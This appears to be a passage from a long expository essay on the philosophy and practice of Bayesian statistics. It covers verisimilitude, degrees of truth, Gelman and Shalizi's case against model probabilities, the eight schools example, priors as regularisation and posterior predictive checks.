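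This needs a definition of closeness to the truth, or verisimilitude, and the one Popper proposed in 1963 failed. By his definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it implies all the truths that the other implies and no extra falsehoods, and also implies either more truths or fewer falsehoods. Suppose that the true effect of the course is 0.28, and compare the hypothesis that it is 0.3 with the hypothesis that it is 5. The first is closer, and it implies the truth that the effect is below 1, which the second does not. But the first also implies the falsehood that the effect is 0.3, which the second does not, so by Popper's definition neither is closer to the truth. David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved in 1974 that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory.

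Later philosophers measured how similar a hypothesis is to the truth instead of counting its consequences, and the result depends on what people care about. Vassend's later paper, *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), uses the example of predicting a tropical storm's top wind speed from its air pressure. Suppose wind speed changes only gently with pressure and the researchers consider only straight lines. An engineer designing a building to survive storms wants to minimize the largest error, so very steep lines have no chance of being the closest. If someone instead called a line close whenever it touches the true curve at any point, steep lines would have the best chance. Few people would want that measure, but sensible measures, such as the largest error and the average error, can also disagree.

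So the probability of a hypothesis depends partly on what the researchers want to use it for. Vassend accepts this, though most Bayesians would deny it. A more serious difficulty is that Bayes's theorem may not give the right number. The likelihood of a slope is still calculated as if the line were exactly true, and nothing guarantees that the result is the probability that the slope is the closest one. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* acknowledges that its new reading may sometimes justify a different rule for updating beliefs.

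The philosopher Jan Sprenger treats the probability as conditional. For him, it is how strongly you would believe that this straight line was true, supposing that one of the lines was. People often reason this way, for example when they say that a coin in a locked cabinet would have a 50% chance of landing heads if someone tossed it, even if nobody ever will.

Sprenger's reading fits the calculation, because each likelihood is already calculated on the supposition that its hypothesis is true. Vassend objects that the reading gives no guidance on choosing the prior. We would have to imagine a world in which rain and pressure follow a straight line, and there are many such worlds. To pick the one most like ours, we again need a measure of similarity. Vassend shows that any ranking of worlds by similarity to ours can be converted into a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice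 versa.

Sprenger describes what Bayesians calculate, while Vassend describes what they would like to know. The difference depends on how badly the straight line fits the world, which no probability calculated inside the model can measure.

Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder say that models are neither true nor false, and recommend giving odds instead of probabilities. A researcher can then favour one model 5 to 1 over another without claiming that either is true. Vassend asks what odds of 5 to 1 on a model could mean if it can't be true. This objection seems right for the posterior odds, which include a prior opinion about the models. It is weaker against the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicted the data than the other, because a false model can predict well.

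### Degrees of truth

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued, more radically, that truth comes in degrees and that we should judge whole models instead of separate sentences. He was criticising Bayesianism as a theory of ideal reasoning, not as a set of statistical methods, but his argument applies to any method that treats a hypothesis as a sentence that is either true or false.

He argues for degrees of truth using examples from ordinary language. "That house is large" is more or less true depending on the size of the house. "There is a shop 500 metres away" may be roughly true but not exactly true. If someone asks whether there is any water in the fridge, "yes, in the cells of the aubergine" is correct in one sense but useless to the person asking.

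Degrees of truth and degrees of belief are different, although people often write both as numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose you have never met Jeff, and you think there is a 50% chance that he is bald. Then you meet him, and he has about half his hair. You now know everything relevant about his head, but "Jeff is bald" still isn't clearly true or clearly false. Collecting more data can reduce uncertainty, but it won't resolve a borderline case like this one.

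Another difference is that degrees of belief in rival hypotheses must add up to 1, while degrees of truth need not, because "the Earth is a sphere" and "the Earth is a slightly flattened sphere" can both be nearly true. The probability of being approximately true didn't work for Vassend because it treats a degree of truth as a degree of belief despite this difference.

Ngo judges models because logical arguments don't reliably preserve degrees of truth. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere is exactly the same distance from its centre. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from its centre, which sounds absurd because the Earth has mountains. Ngo would say that this conclusion is exactly true within the spherical model, and then ask separately how well the model fits the Earth. The model works well for astronomy but doesn't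 help in deciding where to ski.

Ngo also thinks that Bayesian reasoning leaves out most of the work in science. One bit of evidence halves the possibilities that remain. If every physicist with a PhD had contributed one bit towards uniting quantum theory with gravity, he says, they would have finished long ago. They haven't, because the hard part is building a good theory. He accepts Bayes's theorem for the special case where people have already listed all the hypotheses and exactly one is true.

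### Wentworth's reply and Demski's defence

John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that degrees of truth don't help with any of these examples. If the shop is 520 metres away, the statement is wrong by 20 metres, and turning that distance into a degree of truth throws information away. "Large" has several meanings, and we need to know which one the speaker intended, which a Bayesian can treat as ordinary uncertainty.

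Ngo answered that there may be no fact to be uncertain about. An error of one metre is clearly acceptable for the shop, and an error of ten kilometres clearly isn't, but nothing in the speaker's head determines an exact limit between them. Wentworth replied that a Bayesian model can contain a quantity that stays uncertain even when every physical fact is known. In a simple model of a gas, for example, knowing the speed of every particle still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature.

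Abram Demski defended degrees of truth on different grounds. The sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz allowed truth values between 0 and 1, and made the truth of "X is false" equal to 1 minus the truth of X. The sentence's truth value x then has to satisfy x = 1 − x, so it is one half.

Adding one truth value between true and false isn't enough, because "This sentence is either false or half true" creates a new paradox. A full range from 0 to 1 solves the problem as long as truth values change smoothly, but then the language can't contain a sentence that means exactly "this is less than completely true". Demski thinks vague words work in a similar way. Context sets how little hair makes a person bald, and we may not know where that threshold is, but in any context, if Jeff is bald and Sid has less hair than Jeff, then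 Sid is bald too.

Demski makes a good case that a language able to describe its own truth needs something between true and false. Statistics seldom needs that, and Wentworth's advice to make vague claims precise is more useful there. For example, researchers can replace "the course works" with "the course raises the average score by 0.3 standard deviations". If the true gain is 0.283, the statement is wrong by 0.017 standard deviations, and readers can decide whether that matters to them. NHST handles the vague claim badly because it replaces "the course works" with "the effect isn't zero", which could be true of a useless course. A Bayesian who reports a probability for "some effect" makes the same substitution. Researchers can avoid it by reporting an estimate with an interval.

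Whole theories are harder to score because they make errors of many kinds. Newton's theory of gravity is wrong about the orbit of Mercury by 43 seconds of arc per century, and about the clocks on GPS satellites by some 38 microseconds a day. These errors have different units, and physics has no rule for adding them together. Ngo admits that he can't define degrees of truth. Any single score for Newton's theory would depend on what someone wanted to use it for, just as the best straight line for storms did.

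## Gelman's case for Bayesian inference within a model

Andrew Gelman does most of his applied work with Bayesian methods, but he doesn't try to calculate how probable it is that a model is true. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, defend this combination. (Cosma Shalizi is a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University.) They reject what they call the usual story about Bayesian statistics, in which scientists give each of several rival models a probability and watch the probabilities rise and fall as data arrive. Their argument goes roughly like this:

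1. Every model that social scientists use is false, and enough data would show it.
2. A Bayesian can only come to believe a hypothesis that the prior already allows. If every candidate is false, updating will lead to a false one.
3. Adding a candidate called "none of the above" doesn't help, because nobody can calculate how probable the data are under models that nobody has thought of.
4. Even among the listed candidates, the probabilities of models can change enormously with details of the prior that hardly affect any estimate.
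5. So researchers shouldn't treat the posterior probability of a model as the probability that it is true. They should use Bayesian inference to work out what a model implies, and then compare those implications with the data.

Gelman and Shalizi accept that a statistician could in principle build a model with all the right causes, functional forms and noise distribution. They say they have never seen this happen, and that in social science they have never seen anyone come close.

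In a commentary on their paper, Mayo warns against concluding too much from this. A false model can still support true claims. Einstein's account of how gravity bends light may not be exactly right, but radio measurements of the bending still don't fit Newton's prediction. Gelman and Shalizi would mostly agree, since they ask only that a model resemble the world in the respects that matter for the question. They object to giving a probability to the model as a whole.

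They compare the difficulty to the principal-agent problem in economics, the trouble of getting someone else to act in your interests. The agent is an imaginary Bayesian, now often a piece of software, who calculates as if one of the listed hypotheses were exactly true. The principal is the researcher, who knows that none of them is exactly true.

### A fair coin and two wrong candidates

Suppose a coin is fair, but the researchers consider only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 65% of the time. They start at even odds, toss the coin 1,000 times and get 500 heads. The likelihood ratio is

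(0.4 × 0.6)⁵⁰⁰ / (0.65 × 0.35)⁵⁰⁰ = (0.24 / 0.2275)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹¹

The researchers now favour 40% by about 400 billion to 1, and they are wrong. Another 1,000 tosses would make them more certain. Applying Bayes's theorem does not reveal the error. To see it, they would have to compare the 500 heads they got with the number expected from a coin with a 40% chance of heads, which is about 400 in 1,000 tosses, give or take about 15.

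The reason they end up at 40% is that it is the closer of the two hypotheses to the truth, in a particular sense of "closer". The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis matches the process that really produces the data. For each possible result, take the logarithm of its true probability divided by its probability under the hypothesis. Then average these logarithms, giving each result the weight it has in reality. If a coin truly lands heads with probability q, and the hypothesis is that it does so with probability p, the divergence per toss is

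D = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise. For the fair coin, it is 0.0204 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.0472 for the 65% hypothesis. The logarithm of the odds in favour of 40% grows on average by the difference, 0.0267, with each toss. After 1,000 tosses the logarithm has grown by about 26.7, and e^26.7 is again about 400 billion.

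The same thing happens in much more complicated models. Under fairly mild conditions, after n observations the posterior for each hypothesis is roughly

prior × e^(−n(D − D_min))

where D_min is the smallest divergence among the hypotheses that the prior allows. Every hypothesis with a larger divergence loses probability exponentially, so belief concentrates on the best match available, however bad that match is.

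The best match in this sense may not be the most useful hypothesis. Suppose one in every hundred parts from a factory is faulty, and the candidates are "no part is ever faulty" and "one part in five is faulty". A single faulty part rules out the first candidate, which gave that result a probability of zero, and leaves the researchers certain that the second is true. For a batch of 1,000, the first candidate predicts 0 faulty parts and the second predicts 200. The real number is about 10, so a buyer would get a much better forecast from the candidate that was ruled out.

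Belief may not even settle down. If a coin is fair but the only candidates for its probability of heads are 40% and 60%, both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. After 1,000 tosses, about half of the researchers running this experiment would favour one candidate or the other by more than 7,000 to 1. If they kept tossing, each would keep switching between the two candidates forever.

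### "None of the above"

The obvious repair is to reserve some probability for hypotheses that aren't on the list. Suppose the coin researchers had reserved one chance in a million for "some other bias" and spread it evenly over every value from 0 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, "some other bias" would be about 58 times as probable as a bias of 40%, which would have changed their conclusion.

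This worked because the researchers could describe "some other bias" as a single number between 0 and 1 and average the likelihood over its possible values. (Even this leaves out coins whose tosses affect one another.) Someone who studies how people vote can't do the same for "some model of voting that nobody has thought of", because they would have to think of the models before calculating the probability of the data under them. Gelman and Shalizi add that researchers can't safely ignore the catch-all as a small correction, as the coin example illustrates.

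### Estimates are steadier than model probabilities

Gelman and Shalizi also have a technical objection, which applies even if one of the candidate models is right. In the training course example, widening the prior's spread from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the Bayes factor by about 100 but leaves the estimated effect at 0.283. The data can't help choose between the two priors, because the priors differ mainly in how much probability they give to effects of tens or hundreds of standard deviations.

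Gelman (2011), in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, gives this as his technical reason for distrusting the probabilities of models. The problem is a version of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Statisticians have tried for decades to find priors that remove it, but Gelman and Shalizi think it has no solution.

This complaint is weaker when the prior comes from a real theory about the size of the effect, but few theories in social science are specific enough to supply such a prior.

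### Eight schools

A well-known example from *Bayesian Data Analysis*, a textbook Gelman co-wrote, shows how he uses Bayesian inference. Eight American high schools ran coaching programmes for the verbal part of the SAT, a college admissions test scored from 200 to 800. Researchers estimated the effect of coaching in each school separately, and Donald Rubin analysed the results in 1981.

There are two simple ways to read the eight estimates. One is to take each school by itself and conclude that coaching raised scores by 28 points in school A and lowered them by 3 in school C. The other is to assume that coaching has the same effect everywhere and average the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This average is 7.7 points, with a standard error of 4.1.

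Neither the separate estimates nor the overall average is believable. Taking school A by itself (with a flat prior) means accepting a 50% chance that its true effect is above 28 points, although no other school's estimate came near that. Averaging means accepting that the effects in A and C are identical. A significance test doesn't settle the choice. The hypothesis that all eight effects are equal gives a p-value of about 0.70, but the standard errors are so large that the test would miss quite big differences.

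Partial pooling is a compromise. It treats the eight true effects as draws from a bell curve, whose centre and standard deviation the researchers estimate from the same data. If the standard deviation of the true effects is τ and a school's standard error is s, then that school's own estimate gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + s²)

and the common average gets the rest. If τ is zero, the schools are identical and only the average counts. If τ is enormous, the other schools say nothing about this one. If τ is 5 points, school A (standard error 15) gets a weight of 10% on its own result, and school E (standard error 9) gets 24%.

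Because τ is unknown, the Bayesian analysis averages over its possible values, weighting each by how well it fits the data. With a flat prior, a τ of 10 points is about 0.4 times as probable as a τ of zero, and a τ of 20 is about 0.05 times as probable.

| School | By itself (standard error) | Fully pooled | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 (15) | 7.7 | 11 |
| B | 8 (10) | 7.7 | 8 |
| C | −3 (16) | 7.7 | 6 |
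| D | 7 (11) | 7.7 | 8 |
| E | −1 (9) | 7.7 | 5 |
| F | 1 (11) | 7.7 | 6 |
| G | 18 (10) | 7.7 | 11 |
| H | 12 (18) | 7.7 | 8 |

The separate estimates run from −3 to 28, and the partially pooled ones from 5 to 11. This much pooling is reasonable because the standard errors run from 9 to 18, so noise alone would scatter the estimates for eight identical schools about as widely as the separate estimates. School A's estimate of 28 is probably too high for the same reason that significant estimates usually are, namely that it stands out partly by luck.

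When the schools are analyzed separately, the probability that coaching worked better in school A than in school C is about 92%. With partial pooling, it falls to about two in three.

In *Statistical Workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) count this ability to combine information from different sources, such as schools, experiments, places or years, among the virtues of Bayesian inference. They point out that non-Bayesians can fit similar models too. Some non-Bayesians use a cruder rule, combining two datasets if their estimates don't differ significantly and otherwise keeping them apart.

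### Comparing many groups

Comparing every pair of eight schools takes 28 tests. The usual remedy for running so many tests, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence for each comparison. Here it raises the threshold for a difference from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.1, but it leaves the estimates unchanged.

In 2012, Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued that researchers who use partial pooling usually don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because partial pooling pulls the estimates together. Suppose that the true effects of many schools have a standard deviation of 5 points and that each school's estimate has a standard error of 12. Without partial pooling, about 7% of pairs of schools will differ significantly, and in about 18% of those pairs, the school that looks better is really the worse one.

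Now suppose the researchers use partial pooling and announce a difference only if its direction has a probability of at least 97.5%. At most 2.5% of their announcements will then be wrong about the direction. But to reach that probability, the two schools' original estimates must be at least 86 points apart, which almost never happens. The researchers will almost always say that they can't tell which school did better, and they will be right to say so because the data are so noisy.

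The guarantee depends on the assumption that the schools are like draws from one bell curve. If school A had a brilliant teacher and a different programme, partial pooling would pull its result towards those of seven schools that had little in common with it. The researchers should then include that difference in the model.

Partial pooling also helps only with the comparisons included in the model. In the grandmother study, a model of all 24 combinations would probably have pulled the striking result most of the way towards the others, but a Bayesian analysis of only the published combination would have had no other results to pool it with.

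### Priors as stabilising devices

Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as an assumption of the model, like the assumption that gains follow a bell curve. Textbooks usually introduce it as a statement of what the researcher believes, but Gelman and Shalizi think this can't be right for the priors people really use, since most statisticians don't believe their models. The prior's main purpose is regularisation, which means keeping estimates from following every chance pattern in the data. Non-Bayesians also regularise, for example with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Regularisation makes estimates less responsive to the data but more stable, which is often a good trade.

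*Statistical Workflow* discusses an experiment in which researchers gave each of four groups of five rats a different dose of a toxin. From the lowest dose to the highest, the toxin killed 0, 1, 3 and 5 rats. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath fitted an S-shaped curve relating dose to the probability of death, with a flat prior on its steepness, and got a slope of about 10.5.

Then they tested the method by simulating new results from the fitted curve and checking whether the analysis could recover its slope. It usually could, but when one simulated experiment killed 0, 0, 3 and 5 rats, the software returned a slope of about 95,000. A steeper curve fits those numbers at least as well as a shallower one, as long as it passes through 3 in 5 at the third dose. With a flat prior, the slope can therefore grow without limit.

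They replaced the flat prior with a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread of 5, and ruled out negative slopes because the substance is a toxin. A slope of 10 is barely plausible, since it means that multiplying the dose by 2.7 can raise the chance of death from about 1% to 99%. With the new prior, the slope estimate from the real data fell from 10.5 to 6.4.

That is a large change for a prior described as weak, and it shows how little we can learn about the slope from 20 rats. A researcher who prefers the flat prior is still assuming that a slope of 95,000 is as plausible as a slope of 5, which nobody who knows anything about poisons would believe.

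Gelman has become more willing to use strong priors. *Bayesian Workflow*, which he published in 2026 with Vehtari, McElreath and eight others, covers building, fitting, checking and comparing models. In a blog post about the book, *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book from Bin Yu, David Spiegelhalter* (2026), he says that the earlier textbook still had some "Bayesian cringe" about priors. The replication crisis changed his mind, because it showed that what people know before an experiment is often about as informative as the experiment. The results from the Cochrane trials fit this, since a typical trial has 13% power and a reader who ignores what other trials found discards a lot of information.

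### One larger model instead of two rivals

Gelman and Shalizi recommend that researchers with two rival models use continuous model expansion instead of assigning each a probability. This means building a larger model that contains both rivals as special cases.

In their example from political science, Samuel Merrill used surveys and election results from Norway and Sweden to compare two theories of how people choose a party. In the proximity theory, voters prefer the party whose position is closest to their own. In the directional theory, they prefer a party on their side of the issue, especially one that takes that side strongly.

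The theories make different predictions about moderate voters. Suppose positions lie on a scale from −5 to 5, with 0 as neutral, and a voter at 1 can choose between a party at 1 and a party at 3. The proximity theory predicts that this voter chooses the party at 1, and the directional theory predicts the party at 3.

A Bayesian who followed the usual story would calculate the probability of each theory. Gelman would rather let voters care about both things. One simple way to do this is to suppose that a voter at position v gives a party at position p a score of

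2vp − βp²

If β is 0, this is the directional theory, because the score keeps rising as the party moves further out on the voter's side. If β is 1, the score ranks the parties exactly as the proximity theory does, since −(v − p)² differs from 2vp − p² only by v², which is the same for every party. Values in between mix the two theories. With β at 0.5, the voter at 1 likes the two parties equally and would most like a party at 2.

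Researchers can now estimate β instead of choosing a theory. They can also let it vary between countries, or between voters who follow politics and voters who don't, and partially pool the estimates. If the true value of β is about 0.5, the estimate will settle near 0.5. Model probabilities would instead have settled on whichever of the two wrong theories had the smaller divergence, with odds of perhaps 400 billion to 1.

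The eight schools example works the same way. At one extreme all the schools are the same, at the other they are unrelated, and τ describes where the data fall between the two.

Stephen Senn, another statistician who commented on the paper, pointed out that researchers who start with a simple model and find nothing wrong when they check it will probably keep it. They will then report too little uncertainty, because the data would also have been compatible with some versions of the larger model. In the schools example, someone who saw the p-value of 0.70 and decided that all the effects were equal would report a standard error of 4.1 for every school, whereas partial pooling gives roughly 6 to 8. This is a good reason to fit the larger model even when the smaller one passes its checks, as long as there are enough data and computing time.

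### Would a big enough set of models solve the problem?

If the problem is that none of the models under consideration is true, Bayesians could consider more models. Bayesian nonparametric models greatly widen the range. Given enough data, they can fit curves of almost any shape, not just straight lines or other curves with a few adjustable numbers.

Gelman and Shalizi like nonparametric models and want people to use them more, but they don't think these models save the usual account of Bayesian inference. Nonparametric models still make assumptions, such as that one person's answer is independent of another's once the model has accounted for certain facts about both. People choose the priors because they can compute with them, and don't claim that the priors describe anyone's beliefs. In ordinary models with a great deal of data, a 95% posterior interval contains the truth in about 95% of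 studies, but in nonparametric models it may not. A prior that covered everything compatible with what we know would be too complicated to use or understand.

The reply is effective against anyone who hopes to list every possible model. But expanding a model also makes the list longer. Gelman is willing to calculate posterior probabilities for the values of β but not for the two theories that β connects, and it is unclear where he draws the line.

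Gelman raised this problem himself in 2011. In his example, five measurements with a standard deviation of about 10 are used to estimate their true average θ, with a bell curve with a spread of 10 as the prior. This is ordinary inference within a model, which Gelman approves of. If θ is restricted to whole numbers, the results are practically the same, but each possible value of θ becomes a separate model, and he had said that he doesn't like to choose among or average over separate models. He called this a hole in his philosophical foundations, but added that he knew of no alternative that was fully coherent.

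In the coin example, whole-number percentages are so close together, compared with the uncertainty in the data, that one of them will always be nearly right. The candidates 40% and 65% are far apart, and the true value lay in the gap between them. Probabilities over a list therefore seem fairly safe when the list has no large gaps in the region where the truth might be, whether its members are called models or parameter values. But researchers can't see gaps left by possibilities they haven't imagined, so the difficulty remains.

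### What the probabilities mean

Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder agree with Gelman and Shalizi that Bayesians should check their models, but think the rest of the position has a drawback. A posterior is a probability distribution because the prior is one. If the prior is only a device for stabilising estimates, it isn't clear what it means to say there is a two-in-three probability that coaching worked better in school A than in school C. Gelman and Shalizi say that researchers can test a prior against data, and Mayo asks whether a failed test means that the prior described false beliefs or that it stabilised estimates poorly.

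Gelman's answer for cases like the eight schools is in *Statistical Workflow*, which describes the prior as an ideal population of true values from the problems on which someone might use the method. The prior for school A's effect is then the distribution of effects among schools with similar programmes. This is a claim about the world, and the other seven schools provide evidence about it. A probability of two in three that coaching worked better in one school than in another means that, among many pairs of schools with results like these, it would have worked better in the first school in about two-thirds of pairs. Even Neyman could accept a prior of this kind, since it describes frequencies.

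The answer is weaker when there is only one of something. The flat prior on τ in the schools example doesn't describe any real population of studies, and neither does a prior for the size of a single unusual effect. Researchers could still collect other studies for comparison, as van Zwet and colleagues did with clinical trials, but they would have to decide which studies are similar enough. Otherwise the probability is conditional on accepting the model, including the prior, much as in Sprenger's account. This meaning is clear, but most people want more from a probability.

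On this view, the answer to Mayo's question is that the prior is one more assumption of the model, and as with any p-value, the researcher has to work out which assumption is wrong.

### When the question is about rival theories

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder also think that Gelman's approach suits his own problems better than theirs. Gelman usually studies quantities that vary, such as how income relates to voting in different states, and he can add detail to a model until it fits. They usually want to know whether something stays the same beneath the variation. Their example is Kepler, who found three simple laws behind the complicated paths that planets seem to take across the sky. A psychologist may have two theories of memory that lead to completely different models, each of which fits badly in different places. Checking the models would show that both are wrong, which the psychologist already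 knew, and there may be no sensible larger model that contains them.

They would calculate a Bayes factor in this case, but they wouldn't interpret it as Gelman's opponents do in the usual account. If the data favour model A over model B by a million to 1, they say, it would be silly to claim that A is 99.9999% likely to be true, since only two models were compared. They want researchers to check the models too, to see whether comparing them is informative about the world.

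Gelman and Shalizi concede some of this in a footnote. They write that the probabilities of models can be useful for prediction and for understanding structure in data, even if none of the models is plausible as the truth, so long as people don't take the probabilities too seriously. The two sides therefore agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither interprets the probability calculated for a model as the probability that the model is true, but they disagree about whether it is usually worth calculating.

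Gelman now thinks that assigning posterior probabilities to models is usually a bad idea. His 2026 post calls it "misguided", and *Statistical Workflow* recommends other ways of combining models. One is stacking, which weights the models so that their mixture predicts new data as well as possible.

The coin shows how different this is. To predict the next toss, someone who relies on posterior probabilities puts practically all the weight on the 40% hypothesis, and so predicts heads with a probability of 40%. Stacking gives a weight of 0.6 to the 40% hypothesis and 0.4 to the 65% hypothesis, because

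0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.5

which is exactly right for a fair coin. Neither model was true, but a mixture of them predicts perfectly. The weights clearly aren't probabilities of truth, since nobody who had seen the 500 heads would say that the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads 40% of the time.

Real cases won't be this neat, and stacking doesn't show which theory is right. A psychologist who wants to know how memory works may not care that a mixture of 70% of one theory and 30% of another makes the best forecasts. A Bayes factor is better suited to this kind of question, provided that both theories predict the size of the effect in advance.

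But even a perfect way of comparing statistical models wouldn't settle most arguments about theories. The psychologists Denny Borsboom and Brian Haig give the example of the theory that men and women don't differ in intelligence. A researcher might test it with a model in which men and women have the same distribution of IQ scores. If the data rule out that model, the theory could still be true, because IQ tests might measure intelligence imperfectly or be biased against one group.

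Borsboom and Haig conclude that people can be Bayesian about data without being Bayesian about theories, as Gelman is. A scientist could also be Bayesian about theories without being Bayesian about data, by analysing an experiment with an ordinary t-test and then using the result, together with everything else she knows, to decide how strongly to believe the theory. Gelman and Shalizi give good reasons not to trust the probability that software attaches to a statistical model of voting, but those reasons don't show that it is a mistake to be 90% sure of a theory.

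## Checking a model against the data

The researchers who considered only a 40% coin and a 65% coin became almost certain of the 40% coin, although the real coin was fair. They could have found the mistake by asking whether a 40% coin would produce data like theirs. A posterior predictive check answers that question by simulation:

1. Draw a value of the parameter at random from the posterior.
2. Use that value to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
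3. Calculate a test quantity from the simulated data, such as the number of heads.
4. Repeat these steps a few thousand times.
5. Compare the simulated test quantities with the real one.

For the coin, step 1 gives 40% almost every time, since the posterior odds are 400 billion to 1. The simulated data sets have about 400 heads each, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 15.5. The real data had 500 heads, which is 6.5 standard deviations above the expected 400.

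The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that a simulated data set has a test quantity at least as large as the real one:

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

Here y is the real data, y_rep is a simulated data set and T is the test quantity. For the coin, p is about 1 in 10 billion. A p-value very close to 1 is just as suspicious, because it means the real test quantity is unusually small. An ordinary p-value uses the parameter value fixed by the null hypothesis, whereas this one averages over all the parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data.

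The result depends heavily on the test quantity. Suppose the researchers had counted how often the coin switched between heads and tails. A fair coin switches about 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and a 40% coin about 480 times, with a standard deviation of 16. The p-value would typically be about 0.11, so they would probably have kept their false model.

Irwin Guttman proposed the basic idea of posterior predictive checks in 1967, and Donald Rubin gave it its modern form in 1984. Gelman describes in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* how he arrived at it independently while writing a thesis on image reconstruction. The usual test of fit corrects for the number of estimated parameters. But brightness can't be negative, and it was unclear how to make the correction when this limit had fixed some of the parameters. Simulating from the posterior avoided the problem.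 Several journals rejected Gelman, Meng and Stern's paper on the method before it appeared in 1996.

### Twenty trials and three switches

The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* has a small example with 20 trials, each of which gives a 1 or a 0. In order, the results are two 1s, five 0s, five 1s and eight 0s.

Under the model, the trials are independent and each has the same unknown probability θ of a 1. With a flat prior and seven 1s in 20 trials, the posterior for θ has a mean of about 36% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

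The results look clumped, so the test quantity is the number of switches between 1 and 0. The real data have three switches. Data sets simulated from the fitted model have 8.4 on average, and only 2.9% have three or fewer, so the trials probably weren't independent. A researcher who reported only the posterior for θ would have missed this.

If the researcher had used the number of 1s as the test quantity, 59% of the simulated data sets would have had at least seven. The model was bound to do well, because θ is estimated from that same number. A good test quantity measures something that the model didn't fit directly and that matters for the research question.

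The training course shows how the choice depends on the question. The model assumes that individual gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average effect is about 0.28, roughly 39% of people should do worse after the course, and simulated data sets usually have between 15 and 24 such people out of 50. If only five people did worse, the model would be wrong about the shape of the gains, perhaps because most people improved slightly and a few improved enormously. That would hardly affect the estimate of the average effect, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding who should take the course.

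### How this differs from a significance test

Both methods use the probability of data at least as extreme as the observed data, assuming a model is true. They differ in which model researchers test and in what researchers do when it fails the test.

In NHST, researchers usually reject a hypothesis of no effect and take this as support for the theory they already believed. Gelman argues in a 2016 abstract, *Confirmationist and Falsificationist Paradigms in Statistical Practice*, that significance testing therefore only looks like Popper's method of trying to refute theories, and that people use it to confirm the theory they favour. In a posterior predictive check, researchers instead test the model they built and want to use.

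Researchers who run a posterior predictive check on their own model are in the position of Meehl's physicists, because a larger data set makes the check harder to pass. In the earlier example of two theories about the training course, a larger study likewise made it harder for the exact theory to pass its test and easier for the vague one.

With enough data, every model will fail a check. Gelman and Shalizi say that researchers already know their model is false, because they made the simplifications themselves. In their view, researchers check a model to learn how it fails and whether the failure would undermine the conclusions they want to draw. Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to p-values because a graph can show the direction of the misfit as well as its size.

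Researchers can check a model without having a rival model. Jeffreys doubted that there was any point in rejecting a hypothesis without a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi answer that by 1900 physicists had several results that Newtonian physics could not explain, including the orbit of Mercury, and knew that something was wrong with it before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

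A model that passes a check may still be wrong. Gelman and Shalizi say that how strongly a pass supports a model depends on how probable the pass would have been if the model were false. This is Mayo's idea of severity. Passing the check on the number of 1s gives almost no support, because a model of independent trials would pass it even if the trials were strongly dependent. The check on switches is much more severe. Suppose that each trial repeated the previous result 80% of the time and was otherwise a fresh 50–50 draw. The data would then have three or fewer switches about 89% of the time, and eight or more less than once in a thousand tries. Eight switches in the real data would therefore have been good evidence against this kind of dependence.

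### Voters, incomes and redrawn districts

Gelman and Shalizi's main example comes from research on how income affected voting in American presidential elections. Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which the probability that a person votes Republican is

P(Republican) = logit⁻¹(a_s + b × x)

Here x is family income on a five-point scale from −2 (poorest) to 2 (richest), and logit⁻¹ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The intercept a_s varies by state s and is higher in Utah than in California. The slope b, which is the same in every state, measures how much more likely richer voters are to vote Republican.

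When they plotted the survey answers for each state against the fitted curves, the two didn't match. The misfit had a pattern, with flatter slopes in richer states. A statistical model treats whatever it leaves unexplained as patternless noise, so a pattern there means the model has missed something. They replaced b with a separate slope for each state, b_s, and the new model showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

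They never calculated the probability that either model was true. Bayesian inference was useful because partial pooling let them estimate a slope even for states with few survey respondents.

The better model also failed to fit after the 2008 election, especially once the modellers wanted separate estimates for different ethnic groups, so they let support rise and fall with income in more complicated ways. Even then, the graph for New York had an odd bump, where people in the second-lowest income group were much more favourable to John McCain than people just above or below them. The bump was in the raw data, and the model had smoothed away only part of it. Gelman and Shalizi thought the natural next step was to look at other surveys.

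In the other case, from 1994, Gelman and Gary King studied the effects of redrawing state legislative districts in the United States. They measured partisan bias, the extent to which the districts gave one party more seats than the other would get from a similar share of the votes. The standard model for before-and-after data has two parallel lines, one for places that had the treatment and one for places that didn't, and the gap between them is the estimated effect. Here, the gap would show which party gained from redistricting.

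A plot of the data showed that the lines for states that had and had not redrawn their districts weren't parallel. In states that had not redrawn them, a legislature biased towards one party at one election tended to be biased towards it at the next. In states that had, the bias at one election predicted the bias at the next much less well. Redistricting mainly brought partisan bias closer to zero, whichever party the bias had favoured.

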